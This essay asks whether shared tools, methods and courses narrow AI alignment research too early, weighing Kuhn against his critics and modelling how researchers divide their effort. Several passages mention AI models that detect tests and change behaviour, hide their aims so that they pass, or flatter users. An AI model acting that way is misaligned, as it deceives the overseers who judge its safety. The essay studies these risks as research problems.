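# Whether standard tools and recipes narrow AI alignment research too early

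## What standard tools and recipes are, and what the dispute is about

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend, and how to check whether they do. Researchers now do much of their daily work with shared tools, including free software for looking inside models, a few favoured methods for interpreting what they find, and collections of ready-made tests. Introductory courses teach all of these. Critics say these shared resources draw researchers toward questions that are easy to measure and away from harder ones that matter more. Their opponents reply that sciences usually advance this way, by agreeing on tools and working hard on the problems those tools can solve.

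### Why alignment is hard to measure

People who improve a model's abilities get quick feedback by scoring the model on a test, adjusting its training and scoring it again. Alignment researchers have no such score for what they care about most, which is whether a system well beyond human ability would do serious harm. No such system exists yet, and nobody could safely give one the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it would. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, that researchers have to work on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they want to know. Their examples include tests of honesty, probes that read a model's internal state, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault to study it. Experts can reasonably disagree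 about how much a result on a proxy reveals about what it stands in for.

The possibility of deception also makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence, since a model that hid its aims well would pass. Some models can already tell a test from real use and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release for an international review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

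Other sciences can tolerate bad judgement because experiments eventually correct it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Physicists gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. In alignment, the correction might arrive too late, after a developer had released a dangerous system because it was mistakenly judged safe. The choice of tools therefore matters more in alignment than in a field such as entomology. Bowkis and colleagues add that people are bad at judging whether a body of research is broad enough and cannot easily check their answers. The dispute about standard tools depends on that judgement.

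### Four kinds of standard

A software library is ready-made code that programmers call from their own programs. Neel Nanda wrote one called TransformerLens after he left the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic. It is used for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a trained network's insides how it produces its outputs. Such knowledge might help with alignment by letting people catch a model planning something harmful, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring for dangerous cognition first among the field's goals. Researchers in the field study activations, the numbers a network computes on its way from input to output. With TransformerLens they can record activations in a few lines of code, or overwrite some of them while the model runs and see what changes. The library now loads more than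 9,000 open models. It was designed for transformers, which limits its use with other kinds of network. It offers experimental support for Mamba, a rival to the transformer, but its maintainers' benchmark suite does not cover Mamba because the suite assumes a transformer's structure.

The second kind of standard is a dominant method, a technique that many researchers reach for first. In interpretability the clearest case since 2023 is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It answers a practical nuisance. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a web browser sends) and Korean text. One explanation is that the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. An SAE is a small second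 network that tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few active "features" out of a long list:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction that stands for one feature, each f is the strength of that feature on the input at hand, and b is a fixed offset. Most of the f's are zero. To get this result, researchers train the SAE to make the following quantity as small as possible, where x̂ is the sum on the right-hand side above and λ sets how much sparsity counts:

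‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

An invented example with two neurons and three features shows the effect. Let "Korean text" have the direction (1, 0), "HTTP request" the direction (0, 1) and "citation" the direction (0.6, 0.8), with no offset. The activation (1.2, 1.6) then has two exact descriptions: 1.2 units of Korean text plus 1.6 units of HTTP request, or 2 units of citation alone. The strengths add up to 2.8 in the first and 2 in the second, so training pushes the SAE toward the citation. Someone looking only at the neurons would see both fire and learn little. In the run that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, the SAE used 4,096 features to describe the activations of 512 neurons. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Anthropic later found a feature for "sycophantic praise" in one of its commercial models, which interested people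 who worry about flattering or deceitful models.

Nobody has a true list of a model's concepts to check an SAE's features against. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single easy number that would tell them whether an SAE was working and found nothing satisfactory. According to *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), most researchers who went on to improve SAEs relied on a proxy, which was how well the SAE reconstructs activations at a given level of sparsity. In the paper's extreme example, an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one feature at a time, yet teach its users nothing about the model.

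An evaluation harness is software that runs a model on defined tasks and scores the results in a fixed way. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, a task consists of a dataset, a solver that gets an answer out of the model, and a scorer. One example in the documentation is a test psychologists use to see whether a person can track what other people believe. In one item, Hannah and Noah are on a patio where a sweater lies in a bucket. Noah leaves, Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry, and the model is asked where Hannah will look for it. The target answer is "pantry", but it would be "bucket" if the question were about Noah, who didn't see the move. Because the model's answer may be wordy, a language model then checks whether it matches the target. A benchmark is a dataset with a scoring rule that many people use to compare models or methods, and *Inspect* comes with more than 200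 pre-built evaluations that anyone can run on any model. Users can also write their own tasks and scorers, but every task needs some rule for what counts as a good answer.

Training courses are the last part of the standard set. ARENA, a five-week programme in London, received 571 applications for its May and June 2026 round, and 26 people finished it. After an optional week of basics, they spent a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model by reward), evaluating language models and a project of their own. The interpretability week covers TransformerLens, SAEs and several other methods. The TransformerLens documentation in turn directs beginners to ARENA's tutorials.

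### A newcomer's path from course to paper

Suppose a doctoral student in particle physics wants to work on alignment and gets a place at ARENA. In the interpretability week, she reproduces a well-known result about how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The original study traced the parts of the network that produce this answer, which together are called a circuit. For the final project, ARENA's call for applicants suggests applying the same method to other circuits or improving the method. The course has taught her a skill and also given her an idea of what a research question looks like.

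She decides to go on with SAEs. The course exercises described in McDougall's *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduce SAELens, a library for this one method, and Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features. They also show her how to load SAEs that other people have trained and run them with the matching model in TransformerLens. This saves her time and computing, so she looks for a good set and finds Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which covers Google's open Gemma 3 models. She chooses to study Gemma 3 because trained SAEs are available for it and Google's instructions start with SAELens, which she already knows. She may never ask whether Gemma 3 is a good place to look for the kind of misbehaviour that brought her into the field.

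Then she has an idea for training SAEs better and needs to test it. SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues, gives her eight metrics, each designed to finish within an hour or two per SAE, and lets her compare her scores with those of more than 200 other SAEs. She now judges her SAEs better if they score higher on some of the eight metrics. If they were better in a way that none of the metrics measures, she would have no improvement to report. Her paper reports a model, a dataset, a method and a metric, and the next student can change one of the four and write another paper. A recipe is a sequence of steps like this that people reuse with small changes.

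Each standard set a default that she was free to leave, though leaving it would have taken extra time. The defaults also helped her a good deal. ARENA's participants guessed that learning the same material alone would have taken them more than nine weeks. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because they thought researchers relied too much on a single proxy, so at that step she had more criteria to consider than she might have used by herself.

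### Two readings and three claims

Narrowing is a fall in the range of problems or methods that a field works on. The student's path, and many like it, can be read as productive focus, meaning narrowing that yields results which build on one another and that exposes its own failures. On this reading, it matters that her numbers are comparable with everyone else's, because that is how a community finds out that a method falls short. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, supplies the standard defence of this reading. The same paths can also be read as premature narrowing, in which a field commits itself before it has good reason to think that the favoured approach can solve the problem that matters.

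Narrowing can be both premature and productive, because a field can commit to an approach for weak reasons and still get good results by luck. Whether the narrowing was premature depends on the reasons people had when they committed, not on what came of it.

People who argue about standard tools tend to treat three separate claims as one: that the field has narrowed, that the tools caused the narrowing, and that it happened too early.

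Showing that a field has narrowed requires counting its problems or methods at two dates. The popularity of one method is not enough, because if the number of researchers grows, papers on SAEs can multiply while every other line of work grows too. The answer may also depend on how broadly the field is defined, since interpretability could narrow while alignment as a whole broadened. There are signs of variety even within interpretability. In 2026, Neuronpedia prominently features a browser for attention heads (components that move information between words) and Anthropic's "natural language autoencoders" alongside Gemma Scope 2. This shows which tools are available, but it is little evidence of what researchers spend their time on.

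It is harder to tell whether tools cause researchers to crowd into a topic. Good methods attract toolmakers, so a popular tool and a crowded topic would appear together even if the tool had drawn nobody in. Nanda modelled the interface of TransformerLens on Garcon, an internal tool at Anthropic, and wrote the library because outsiders had little software for this kind of work. The style of research therefore came first, and the library opened it to people without a large company behind them. The library diverted effort if those people would otherwise have worked on something different in alignment, but added effort if they would not have worked on alignment at all. The cause also matters for remedies, because building different tools would change little if funding or reviewers' tastes were responsible.

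Narrowing the field is a bet on particular methods, and nobody can directly check whether SAEs or honesty benchmarks are leading toward a solution. Someone can therefore accept that the tools have narrowed the field and still think the timing was right. Bowkis and colleagues give a specific reason for concern, which is that findings that share assumptions and methods tend to be wrong together. Ten reassuring studies that use one proxy are weaker evidence than ten that use different ones, and an assessor who treats them as independent will be too confident.

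### What evidence could settle

Publication records are the closest thing to a test of whether a field has narrowed, because one can count its topics and methods each year and see whether the counts change after a tool appears. But the records leave out research that was never done, and using records from biology or physics as evidence about alignment requires an argument that alignment research behaves the same way.

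Anyone can read a library's code and documentation and see which questions it makes easy to study, but that does not establish that researchers choose questions because they are easy to study. Similarly, a training programme's syllabus shows what newcomers learn to treat as normal, but surveys before and after the course cannot show what the same people would have done without it. Finding that out requires a controlled experiment that changes only the starting instructions or the tools. Such experiments are now practical because AI agents can do some of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), for instance, Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 examples to train an early version of another Anthropic model to nearly match the released version's scores on ten known failures. The researchers caution that this finding "does not directly apply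 to overall alignment". Agents that share one set of weights may also converge on the same questions, or fail to, for reasons that don't apply to people.

Philosophical argument can identify the conditions under which narrowing would be reasonable, but it can't establish whether alignment research meets them. Formal models of research communities can be used to calculate how many approaches a group should keep pursuing, though the results are only as good as the assumptions about how scientists learn from one another. A case history, such as the rise of SAEs and the doubts that followed, can show whether a real community noticed problems with its favourite method and how long it took. However, it is only one case, and we can't observe what would have happened if the field had chosen otherwise.

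The remaining evidence is the arguments of researchers themselves, who know the neglected problems first-hand and whose tools, grants or reputations often depend on the answer. They can identify a problem that few people work on, but their testimony can't settle whether more people would have made progress on it.

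## Kuhn's argument that narrow research is productive, and his critics

Thomas Kuhn defended narrow research in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He drew most of his evidence from physics, chemistry and astronomy, in periods when those sciences had already had a large success. Whether his reasons apply to alignment depends on how much they rely on a field having had such a success.

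Kuhn used "paradigm" to mean the achievements, methods and standards that a research community shares and works from. In *The Route to Normal Science*, the book's second chapter, he writes that an achievement can found a paradigm if it is impressive enough to draw people away from rival ways of working and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. In the normal science that follows, researchers extend the paradigm by solving the problems it supplies, without questioning it.

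His best-developed example is electricity. In the early eighteenth century, almost every important experimenter had a different view of it. Some took attraction and friction as the basic phenomena and put off studying conduction. Others started from conduction, thought of electricity as a fluid, and had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. The fluid idea led several of them to think of bottling electricity, and in the early 1740s at least two people independently made the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin then explained how the jar worked. His explanation did more than anything else to win over the other experimenters, although his theory never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Kuhn concludes that a theory has to seem better than its competitors to become a paradigm, but that it doesn't have to explain all the facts, and none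 ever has.

### How restriction pays off

Once electricians agreed on a paradigm, they stopped arguing about foundations and stopped trying to study everything electrical at once. Kuhn acknowledges that normal scientists work on "minuscule" areas with "drastically restricted vision", and that they often fail to see phenomena that don't fit the paradigm.

In return for a narrower focus, researchers gain depth. Experimenters had earlier measured electrical attraction with ordinary pan balances and found no consistent regularity. Coulomb built special apparatus to measure the force between point charges, and found that it falls off with the square of the distance. He knew what to build because electricians by then believed that every particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance, and the force between such particles was the only one he could safely expect to follow a simple rule.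 Similarly, Newton's work implied that a single constant fixes the strength of the gravitational attraction between any two masses, but for a century after his *Principia* nobody devised apparatus that could measure it. Experimenters kept remeasuring it long after Cavendish's measurement in the 1790s. Kuhn thinks few people would take such trouble without a theory guaranteeing that there was a stable number to find.

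Precision in turn lets researchers notice problems. An anomaly is a result that contradicts what the paradigm led them to expect, so people with no definite expectations can't find one. In *The Response to Crisis*, a later chapter, Kuhn mentions the puzzling weight relations that eighteenth-century chemists observed in their reactions. These were only an annoyance until chemists developed better techniques for handling gases, and then they became a source of crisis.

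Kuhn's last step is to argue that the restriction loosens when the paradigm stops working. If able researchers go long enough without resolving an important anomaly, they begin to propose differing changes to the paradigm, until they can't agree on what it is. Kuhn calls this a crisis. Sometimes ordinary methods solve the problem after all, and sometimes researchers shelve it for a later generation with better tools. In the remaining cases, a new candidate for paradigm appears and people fight over it. Until a crisis comes, Kuhn advises against changing tools. The philosopher Samuel Schindler, in *Normal Science*, quotes Kuhn's comparison with manufacturing: "retooling is an extravagance to be reserved for the occasion that demands it."

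Kuhn holds that people who work narrowly will discover the limits of their own approach, and more reliably than people who keep an open mind from the start. This is a stronger claim than the familiar one that specialists get more done.

### Important problems that do not fit

The book also contains a passage that critics of standard tools could use almost unchanged. In the fourth chapter, *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, Kuhn compares the problems of normal science to jigsaws and crosswords. By a puzzle he means a problem that researchers assume has a solution, with rules for what counts as one. Someone who arranges jigsaw pieces into an abstract picture may produce something more original than the scene on the box, but she hasn't solved the jigsaw.

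Kuhn says a good puzzle doesn't have to matter to anybody. The most pressing problems, such as curing cancer or designing a lasting peace, are often not puzzles at all, he says, because they may have no solution. He compares them to a jigsaw whose pieces come at random from two different boxes. The pieces might conceivably fit together, but nobody could use the jigsaw to test skill, because a person who failed would not know whether she or the puzzle was at fault.

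Kuhn argues that a paradigm gives a research community a way to choose problems it can assume are soluble. The community tends to reject other problems as metaphysical, as another discipline's business or as too much trouble. A paradigm can even "insulate the community" from socially important problems that people can't state with its concepts and instruments, Kuhn writes. He thinks such problems can be a distraction, and that normal science seems to progress quickly partly because its practitioners take up problems that only their own lack of ingenuity should keep them from solving.

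The speed and the neglect therefore have the same cause, so rapid progress is poor evidence that a field is getting closer to what matters. The insulation may do little harm to a physicist measuring spectral lines. But many alignment researchers chose their field because of a socially important problem, and insulation from that problem would defeat their purpose.

### Training, dogma and Popper's objection

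Kuhn's account of how scientists acquire a paradigm drew the harshest criticism. In his fifth chapter he argues that they learn it more from solved problems than from stated rules. A student of Newtonian mechanics learns what "force" and "mass" mean more from doing exercises than from reading textbook definitions. Later problems are harder and have fewer precedents, but teachers still model them closely on earlier successes. Kuhn later called such solved problems "exemplars". He thinks this method works so well that scientists can talk ably about the hypotheses behind their current research and yet be little better than laymen at describing the foundations of their field. An ARENA student who reproduces a known circuit learns in the same way.

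Kuhn had already defended this sort of education in 1959, at a conference in Utah on how to identify creative scientific talent. The setting was provocative because psychologists and educators tended to associate creativity with flexibility and open-mindedness. IAI's *Thomas Kuhn and why radicals need tradition* cites J. P. Guilford, who worried in 1950 that mass education discouraged creative people by stressing conformity. In "The Essential Tension", as Schindler recounts it, Kuhn answered that science students spend years on textbook problems, often reading no research papers until they start their dissertations, and that this "dogmatic initiation" serves science well. He argued that it trains people to solve puzzles within a tradition, and that their concentrated effort is also the most likely to produce the discoveries that break it.

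Kuhn gave his next essay on the subject a less cautious title, "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research". He presented it in 1961 and published it in 1963. Schindler says that by "dogma" Kuhn chiefly meant a deep commitment to a paradigm and the expectation that its puzzles have solutions, though Kuhn also wrote that students are "neither invited nor equipped to evaluate" the tradition they are entering. He seems to have regretted the word, since he later forbade reprints of the essay and agreed to take part in a 1965 colloquium in London only if the organisers removed "dogma" from his session's title.

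The papers from that colloquium appeared five years later in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). In his contribution, Karl Popper, who held that science advances when people make bold conjectures and try hard to refute them, attacked normal science. He conceded that it exists and thanked Kuhn for pointing it out. But he wrote that the normal scientist has been badly taught and is "a victim of indoctrination" who has learned a technique without asking for the reasons behind it. Popper felt sorry for such scientists. He thought that if their attitude became normal, it would endanger science and even civilisation.

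Popper also disputed Kuhn's history. He thought Kuhn's picture fitted astronomy fairly well but not the theory of matter, because at least three theories of matter had competed since antiquity and people had argued about them fruitfully all that time. Popper admitted that everyone thinks inside some framework, but insisted that "if we try, we can break out of our framework at any time".

Schindler replies that Popper and many later readers, including friendly ones, have misdescribed the normal scientist. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* the word "dogma" and its relatives occur only twice, once about ancient Greek science and once about theology. Kuhn's scientists commit themselves to a paradigm because it has solved problems that its rivals could not, and they have no good reason to give it up until a better alternative exists. They are also pragmatic. Every theory conflicts with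 some of the evidence, so anyone who gave up theories at the first conflict would have none left, and anyone who stopped to examine every anomaly would get little done. Schindler argues that if normal scientists were dogmatic, they would have no reason to look so hard for evidence to fill the gaps in their theories, or ever to change paradigms. Astronomers didn't observe the shift in the apparent positions of stars that Copernicus's system implied until 1838, which was 295 years after he published it.

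The astronomers' persistence seems weaker evidence than Schindler suggests, because they were looking for something their theory predicted, and a dogmatic believer would do the same. His point about reasons is harder to dismiss. Popper himself said that he had "always stressed the need for some dogmatism", because people who give in to criticism too easily never find out how powerful their theories are. The two sides may therefore disagree less about whether scientists should persist than about what justifies persisting. On Schindler's reading, the paradigm's record justifies it, so researchers who persist without a comparable record can't rely on Kuhn's defence.

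Neither side had much evidence about what scientists normally do. L. Pearce Williams, a historian who commented on both in the same volume, said that the history of science could not yet support a philosophy of this kind. He gave examples that pointed in different directions. The spectroscopists of 1870 to 1900 measured the spectra of the elements ever more precisely and refuted very little, but they were surely scientists. Michael Faraday's published papers on electricity in the 1830s look like pure puzzle-solving, with each step following from the last, but his diary, letters and notes show that he had been testing fundamental hypotheses about matter and force since 1821. Papers can look more conventional than the thinking that led to them, which is a reason for caution when judging from publications how narrow a field is.

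### What has to be in place first

Kuhn's argument that narrow research is productive depends on at least three conditions, though he never listed them. Researchers need an earlier achievement that convinced them to commit to an approach, problems that they can expect to have solutions, and some way of noticing when the approach has failed. It isn't obvious that alignment researchers have any of these.

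Someone could argue that alignment researchers do have such an achievement, citing the circuits traced inside language models or the readable features that Bricken and colleagues extracted. Kuhn didn't set the standard very high. He says a paradigm's success is at first "largely a promise of success", visible in a few incomplete examples. Margaret Masterman, who worked in the computer sciences, set it lower still in the volume that Lakatos and Musgrave edited. She counted at least twenty-one senses of "paradigm" in Kuhn's book and argued that the basic one is an artefact that people can use to solve puzzles, even before there is any theory. By that standard, a software library with a method built into it might qualify.

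Kuhn argues that a paradigm wins acceptance by outperforming its competitors on problems that practitioners already consider acute. For interpretability researchers, neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts were such a problem, and sparse autoencoders made visible progress on it. In alignment, the acute problem is the danger from systems far more capable than people, and no tool has solved an instance of it. A commitment to sparse autoencoders could therefore be well justified in interpretability research but poorly justified in alignment research.

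Masterman had observed that researchers in newer fields eagerly adopted Kuhn's word "paradigm". Williams replied that a drowning man also clutches at a straw. Courses and software wouldn't show that alignment research has a paradigm, because a field can have them without one. Kuhn says that in the natural sciences, specialist journals, societies and a place in the curriculum have usually come with a group's first paradigm, but he exempts medicine, technology and law, which exist mainly to meet an outside social need. Alignment research looks more like these fields than like a natural science such as optics.

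Researchers can most easily justify expecting a solution when the problem is small. A trained network carries out a definite calculation, and researchers with access to the model can read every number in it, so there is some answer to how it produced a given sentence. That answer may be too long for a person to understand. Kuhn adds that scientists can assume their problems are soluble only while they take the paradigm for granted. A researcher who asks which feature in a sparse autoencoder stands for deceit has assumed that there is one. If there isn't, she may spend years on a problem that has no solution.

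Cancer research since 1962 gives some encouragement. Doctors can now cure several kinds of cancer, partly because researchers split one huge problem into questions about particular tumours and drugs. So a pressing problem that isn't a puzzle in Kuhn's sense can still contain puzzles. But cancer researchers could check their partial answers against an outcome that mattered, which was whether patients lived longer.

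Kuhn writes that a scientist who builds a device to measure the wavelength of light has to show, from optical theory, that the numbers it gives are wavelengths. If he can't, his colleagues "may well conclude that he has measured nothing at all". Researchers who score a model's honesty also get a number, but it is a proxy, and they have no equivalent of optical theory to show what it measures.

The need to notice failure raises the hardest questions, partly because the scientists in Kuhn's examples notice it slowly. In normal science, he says, failure to solve a puzzle discredits the scientist, not the theory. For sixty years after Newton's first calculation, his theory predicted only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point in its orbit closest to the earth. Some people proposed changing the law of gravitation, but few took them seriously. In 1750 Clairaut showed that the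 mathematics had been wrong and the law could stand, so patience was the right policy.

Astronomers were also patient when Newton's theory failed to give the correct motion of Mercury, and they kept the theory. The discrepancy, discovered in 1859, was resolved only by Einstein's general theory of relativity more than half a century later, and Kuhn says it played no part in causing the crisis that led to that theory. In the meantime, astronomers could not have known whether Newton's theory would eventually explain the anomaly or have to be replaced, and Kuhn offers no rule for deciding. An anomaly may become urgent because it affects a basic principle, because it has long resisted solution, or because it has practical consequences, as errors in astronomy did for the calendar in Copernicus's day.

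Alignment researchers have some advantages over the astronomers. They can run an experiment in days and deliberately plant a fault in a model to find out whether a method detects it. They can also criticise their own measures, as Karvonen and colleagues did with SAEBench. But a planted fault tests a method only against the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. A model that hid its aims might also produce no anomaly at all, a problem astronomers did not face when tracking planets. The astronomers were also under less time pressure.

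### Why some critics want rivals all the time

Kuhn thought that scientists never abandon a paradigm just because it fails. They reject one only in the same decision by which they accept another. He saw this as a fact about history. Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher who knew Kuhn's work well, thought it was a reason for scientists to develop alternatives before their paradigm ran into trouble.

In *Against Method* (1975), Feyerabend supported this with an example from the physics of heat. The second law of thermodynamics, in its original form, ruled out any device that draws heat from surroundings at one temperature and turns all of it into motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw that tiny grains in water jiggled without stopping. A jiggling grain does in effect turn the water's heat into motion, so it contradicts the law. Closer observation could not have shown this, since it would have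 meant following a grain's exact path and measuring the minute amount of heat it took up. In 1905 Einstein used the rival theory, that heat is the motion of molecules, to calculate how far such grains should drift on average. Jean Perrin later confirmed the prediction by experiment, and Brown's observation became a refutation of the original law.

If Feyerabend is right, Kuhn's argument has a gap, because people working inside a paradigm can't see some of its failures, however precise their work is. A field with one method would then lack both a replacement and some of the evidence that it needs one. In alignment, for example, a technique unrelated to sparse autoencoders might detect a concept for which they have no feature. However, Einstein could do his calculation only because Maxwell, Boltzmann and others had spent decades developing the molecular theory in detail. The case therefore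 supports developing a few rivals thoroughly more than it supports having a great many ideas.

Feyerabend's contribution to the 1970 volume, "Consolations for the Specialist", advised scientists to hold on to a promising theory despite difficulties while continuing to invent others that conflict with it. He claimed that scientists had always done both at once, whereas Kuhn described the two as alternating. Nineteenth-century physicists worked with mechanics, a theory of heat that did without molecules, and Maxwell's electromagnetism, and the conflict between mechanics and electromagnetism caused the difficulties that led to relativity. Feyerabend also joked that everything Kuhn said about normal science would remain true of organised crime, since safe-breakers solve puzzles too. Kuhn's description leaves out the purpose of the activity, and critics make the same complaint about researchers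 who choose alignment problems for their tractability.

Imre Lakatos, who edited the volume with Alan Musgrave, looked for a rule that would tell scientists whether their persistence was paying off. He replaced the paradigm with the "research programme", which consists of a hard core of assumptions that its members agree not to give up and a protective belt of further assumptions that they may change to deal with anomalies. Making such changes is legitimate. What matters is what comes of them, and Lakatos stated the test in his essay "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes" for a series of theories T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, each a modification of the one before that keeps all of its unrefuted content:

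- The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory has excess empirical content over its predecessor, that is, if it predicts some novel and until then unexpected fact.
- It is also empirically progressive if experiment bears out some of that excess content, so that each new theory leads to the discovery of a new fact.
- A series that is progressive in both ways is progressive. Any other is degenerating.

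Suppose, hypothetically, that a sparse autoencoder has no feature for a concept the model clearly uses, and its supporters say it was too small. If they only train bigger ones until the concept turns up, they have explained away a miss. But if they also predict that the bigger one will contain a feature nobody has looked for, and that switching it off will stop the model from making a certain kind of mistake, and this happens, the excuse has led to a discovery. A rising score on a familiar benchmark wouldn't be enough, because people already expected the score to rise.

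Lakatos's test is less demanding than Popper's and more demanding than Kuhn's, and it can be applied while a programme is still popular. However, Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover and that its members are not irrational to stay. Feyerabend objected that such a standard has practical force only with a time limit, and that any limit would be arbitrary, since a long decline may turn out to be the start of a longer advance. A funder could still use the test to compare programmes, but not to decide when to stop funding one.

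A field can avoid this difficulty by never putting everyone in a single programme. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, defends this policy in *Is Water H₂O?* (2012), recommending that scientists cultivate several systems of practice in each field. Eighteenth-century chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to give off, could explain why metals resemble one another by saying that all metals contained it. Lavoisier's oxygen chemistry had no good explanation for this resemblance. Chang thinks that chemists dropped phlogiston too early, and that keeping it longer might have led them sooner to ideas about chemical energy and electrons.

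Chang distinguishes the benefits of tolerating several systems from those of letting them interact. Tolerance protects against having chosen the wrong system, and different systems can serve different purposes. Interaction lets people borrow results or combine methods, as the engineers of satellite navigation did when they used Newtonian mechanics for the orbits, quantum physics for the clocks and relativity for the corrections. Chang can accept most of what Kuhn says about the value of commitment, provided that different groups commit to different systems. Kuhn's account allows for this because, as Schindler points out, Kuhn thought it could be rational to keep an old paradigm while others, just as rationally, adopted a new one.

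Chang's view is less reassuring about resources, because chemists keeping phlogiston alive beside oxygen would have needed people, laboratories and students for both. Kuhn's argument for in-depth research implies that a tradition with too few people never becomes precise enough to reveal its own faults. The historical examples don't show how many traditions a small field can support before that happens.

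## Models of how many approaches a research community should keep alive

Since 1990, philosophers of science have used simple mathematical models to study how a research community should divide its effort. Each model has researchers, methods they can choose between, and a rule for choosing. The modeller then works out how often the community finds the right answer. In most of these models, the community does better if some members work on a method other than the current favourite. How many should do so, and for how long, depends on numbers the modellers had to make up.

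### Kitcher's two methods

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) considers the chemists who gave up phlogiston for Lavoisier's chemistry. He imagines that just before noon on 23 April 1787 the evidence favoured phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49, and that an experiment at noon reversed the figures. If every chemist always worked on the better-supported theory, they would all have changed sides as soon as they heard the result. No individual would have made a mistake, but Kitcher thinks anyone in charge of the whole community would have wanted people on both sides while the evidence was so close.

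He then analyses a simpler case, in which chemists want to find the structure of a molecule and can use either X-ray images or guesswork with toy models. The chance that a method succeeds depends on the number of people, n, who work on it:

p(n) = P(1 − e^(−kn))

P is the chance the method would have with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly extra people help. Each new person adds less than the one before. Suppose the two methods have ceilings P₁ and P₂, share the same k and cannot both succeed. A community of N people then has its best chance when this many work on method 1:

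n = (kN + ln P₁ − ln P₂) / 2k

So a community should divide if it is large, if its methods respond quickly to added effort, or if their prospects are similar. Otherwise the formula gives N or more, meaning everyone should work on method 1.

Kitcher also asks whether researchers would divide themselves this way. In his model, researchers who care only about finding the truth all choose the method with the best prospects, so they don't divide at all. Researchers who want to win a prize may spread out, because each one's chance of winning with a method falls as more people use it. Kitcher shows that under some conditions a community of these prize-seekers comes very close to the best division.

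Kitcher's model assumes that researchers know every method's chances of success, which real researchers don't. He defends this as an idealised version of the ordinary judgement that too many people are working on something. The model also assumes that everyone can tell whether an answer is correct, and this matters more for alignment. Alignment researchers mostly have results on proxies, so those seeking credit would choose approaches according to what reviewers reward, which may be the wrong thing.

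### An illustration with 100 researchers

The numbers in this example are invented. A hundred researchers choose between method A and method B. If n of them work on A and m on B, the chances of success are:

A: 0.6(1 − e^(−n/20))

B: 0.3(1 − e^(−m/20))

Kitcher's formula would put 57 people on A and 43 on B. But it assumes that the methods can't both succeed, and two approaches to a safety problem might well both work. Suppose instead that they succeed or fail independently. Writing a for e^(−n/20) and b for e^(−m/20), the chance that both fail is:

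(0.4 + 0.6a)(0.7 + 0.3b) = 0.28 + 0.42a + 0.12b + 0.18ab

Since n and m add up to 100, ab is always e^(−5), and only the two middle terms change. Their product is fixed, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens when b/a = 3.5, or n − m = 20 ln 3.5 ≈ 25. The best split is therefore about 62 to 38.

If nobody is in charge and each researcher expects an equal share of the credit her method earns, her expected credit is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people working on it. With 72 people on A and 28 on B, this is 0.0081 for both methods. Anyone who switched would make her new method more crowded and expect slightly less credit, so the community stays at that split.

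Finally, suppose that results on B earn half as much credit because they are hard to grade. The community then settles at 93 on A and 7 on B, where a researcher's expected credit is about 0.0064 on A and 0.0063 on B.

| How the researchers divide | On A | On B | Chance that at least one method succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best split | 62 | 38 | 0.682 |
| Equal shares of credit | 72 | 28 | 0.678 |
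| Half credit for B | 93 | 7 | 0.630 |
| Everyone on A | 100 | 0 | 0.596 |

Getting the split slightly wrong lowers the result very little. Even a 50 to 50 split gives 0.674. The grading problem lowers the result much more, although B is as promising as before and everyone knows it. If B earned only 40% as much credit as A, nobody would work on it.

Kitcher also considered methods that need a critical mass of people before they get anywhere. Suppose A and B keep their ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3, but each needs 30 people to reach its ceiling, and progress is slow at first:

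p(n) = P(3(n/30)² − 2(n/30)³)

If all 100 researchers start on method A, each has a 0.006 chance of winning the credit. Someone who moved to method B alone would have a chance of about 0.001, so nobody moves. But moving 30 people to B would raise the chance that at least one method succeeds from 0.60 to 0.72. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. In this example, a group of seven would lose by moving, but a group of eight would gain, and others would then gain by following. A funder who wants to revive a neglected line of work might therefore do better to fund one group of eight than eight people in different places.

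### Learning from one another's results

In Kitcher's model, researchers know each approach's odds of success from the start. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, modeled researchers who have to learn those odds from experiments, and found that they sometimes do better if they know less about one another's results.

He gives an example with four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, who put the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment she thinks is better, so only C and D test the new one. The new treatment is better, but by bad luck both get mildly discouraging results. When all four share their findings, even D's confidence in the new treatment falls to 0.46. Everybody now works on the old treatment, so they get no more evidence about the new one and never learn that it is better.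 If D had not heard about C's result, her confidence would have stayed at about 0.56 and she would have tested the new treatment again.

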